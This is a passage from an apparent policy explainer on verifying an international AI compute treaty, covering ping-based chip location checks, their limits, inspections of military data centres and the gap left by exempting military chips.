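Between inspections, a ping-based system could check a chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within roughly 1,000 km of the server. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer.

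CSET judges this the most practical method when physical inspections follow up suspicious results. Its cost would be significant but feasible, and it would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. It would work best if a single organisation were responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner, and an independent third party ran the servers.

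CSET also warns that the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key could make another device respond in its place. Precision is a bigger problem for state compute. A range of 1,000 km may be enough to show that a chip sold to Singapore isn't in Beijing, but it can't distinguish a civilian data centre from a military one in the same region. Knowing a chip's correct location also doesn't reveal who is renting it.

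Classified networks often have no connection to the internet, so their chips couldn't respond to remote checks. Inspectors would have to visit the data hall or install a server there that both sides trusted.

### Sovereignty and military secrets

The United States and China would each be reluctant to let the other's inspectors into a top-secret data centre. Even a count of chips would reveal something about military strength, and a list of addresses could help an enemy choose targets. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information, but consider this a smaller danger than a race to superintelligence. A government that doubts superintelligence is close may disagree.

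Under the New START nuclear treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on missiles while covers hid the warheads' design. Inspectors could similarly count sealed servers and check their serial numbers without seeing any code. That would be enough to verify a limit on the number of chips, but not to show that the servers weren't training agents.

A state might also refuse an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat refusal as a violation in itself, as nuclear inspectors can, so that nobody has to prove what the site contained. Whistleblowers might help as well, but they would need protection from their own government, and a military unit can staff a secret project with a few loyal people more easily than a company can.

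Exempting military chips from inspection would be the simplest way to protect military secrets, but those chips could then do the work that the treaty bans. With 50,000 exempt H100e, each side could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's upper limit, in about 14 hours. The IAEA has operated with a similar gap for decades because it cannot inspect the weapons programmes of the five recognised nuclear powers.
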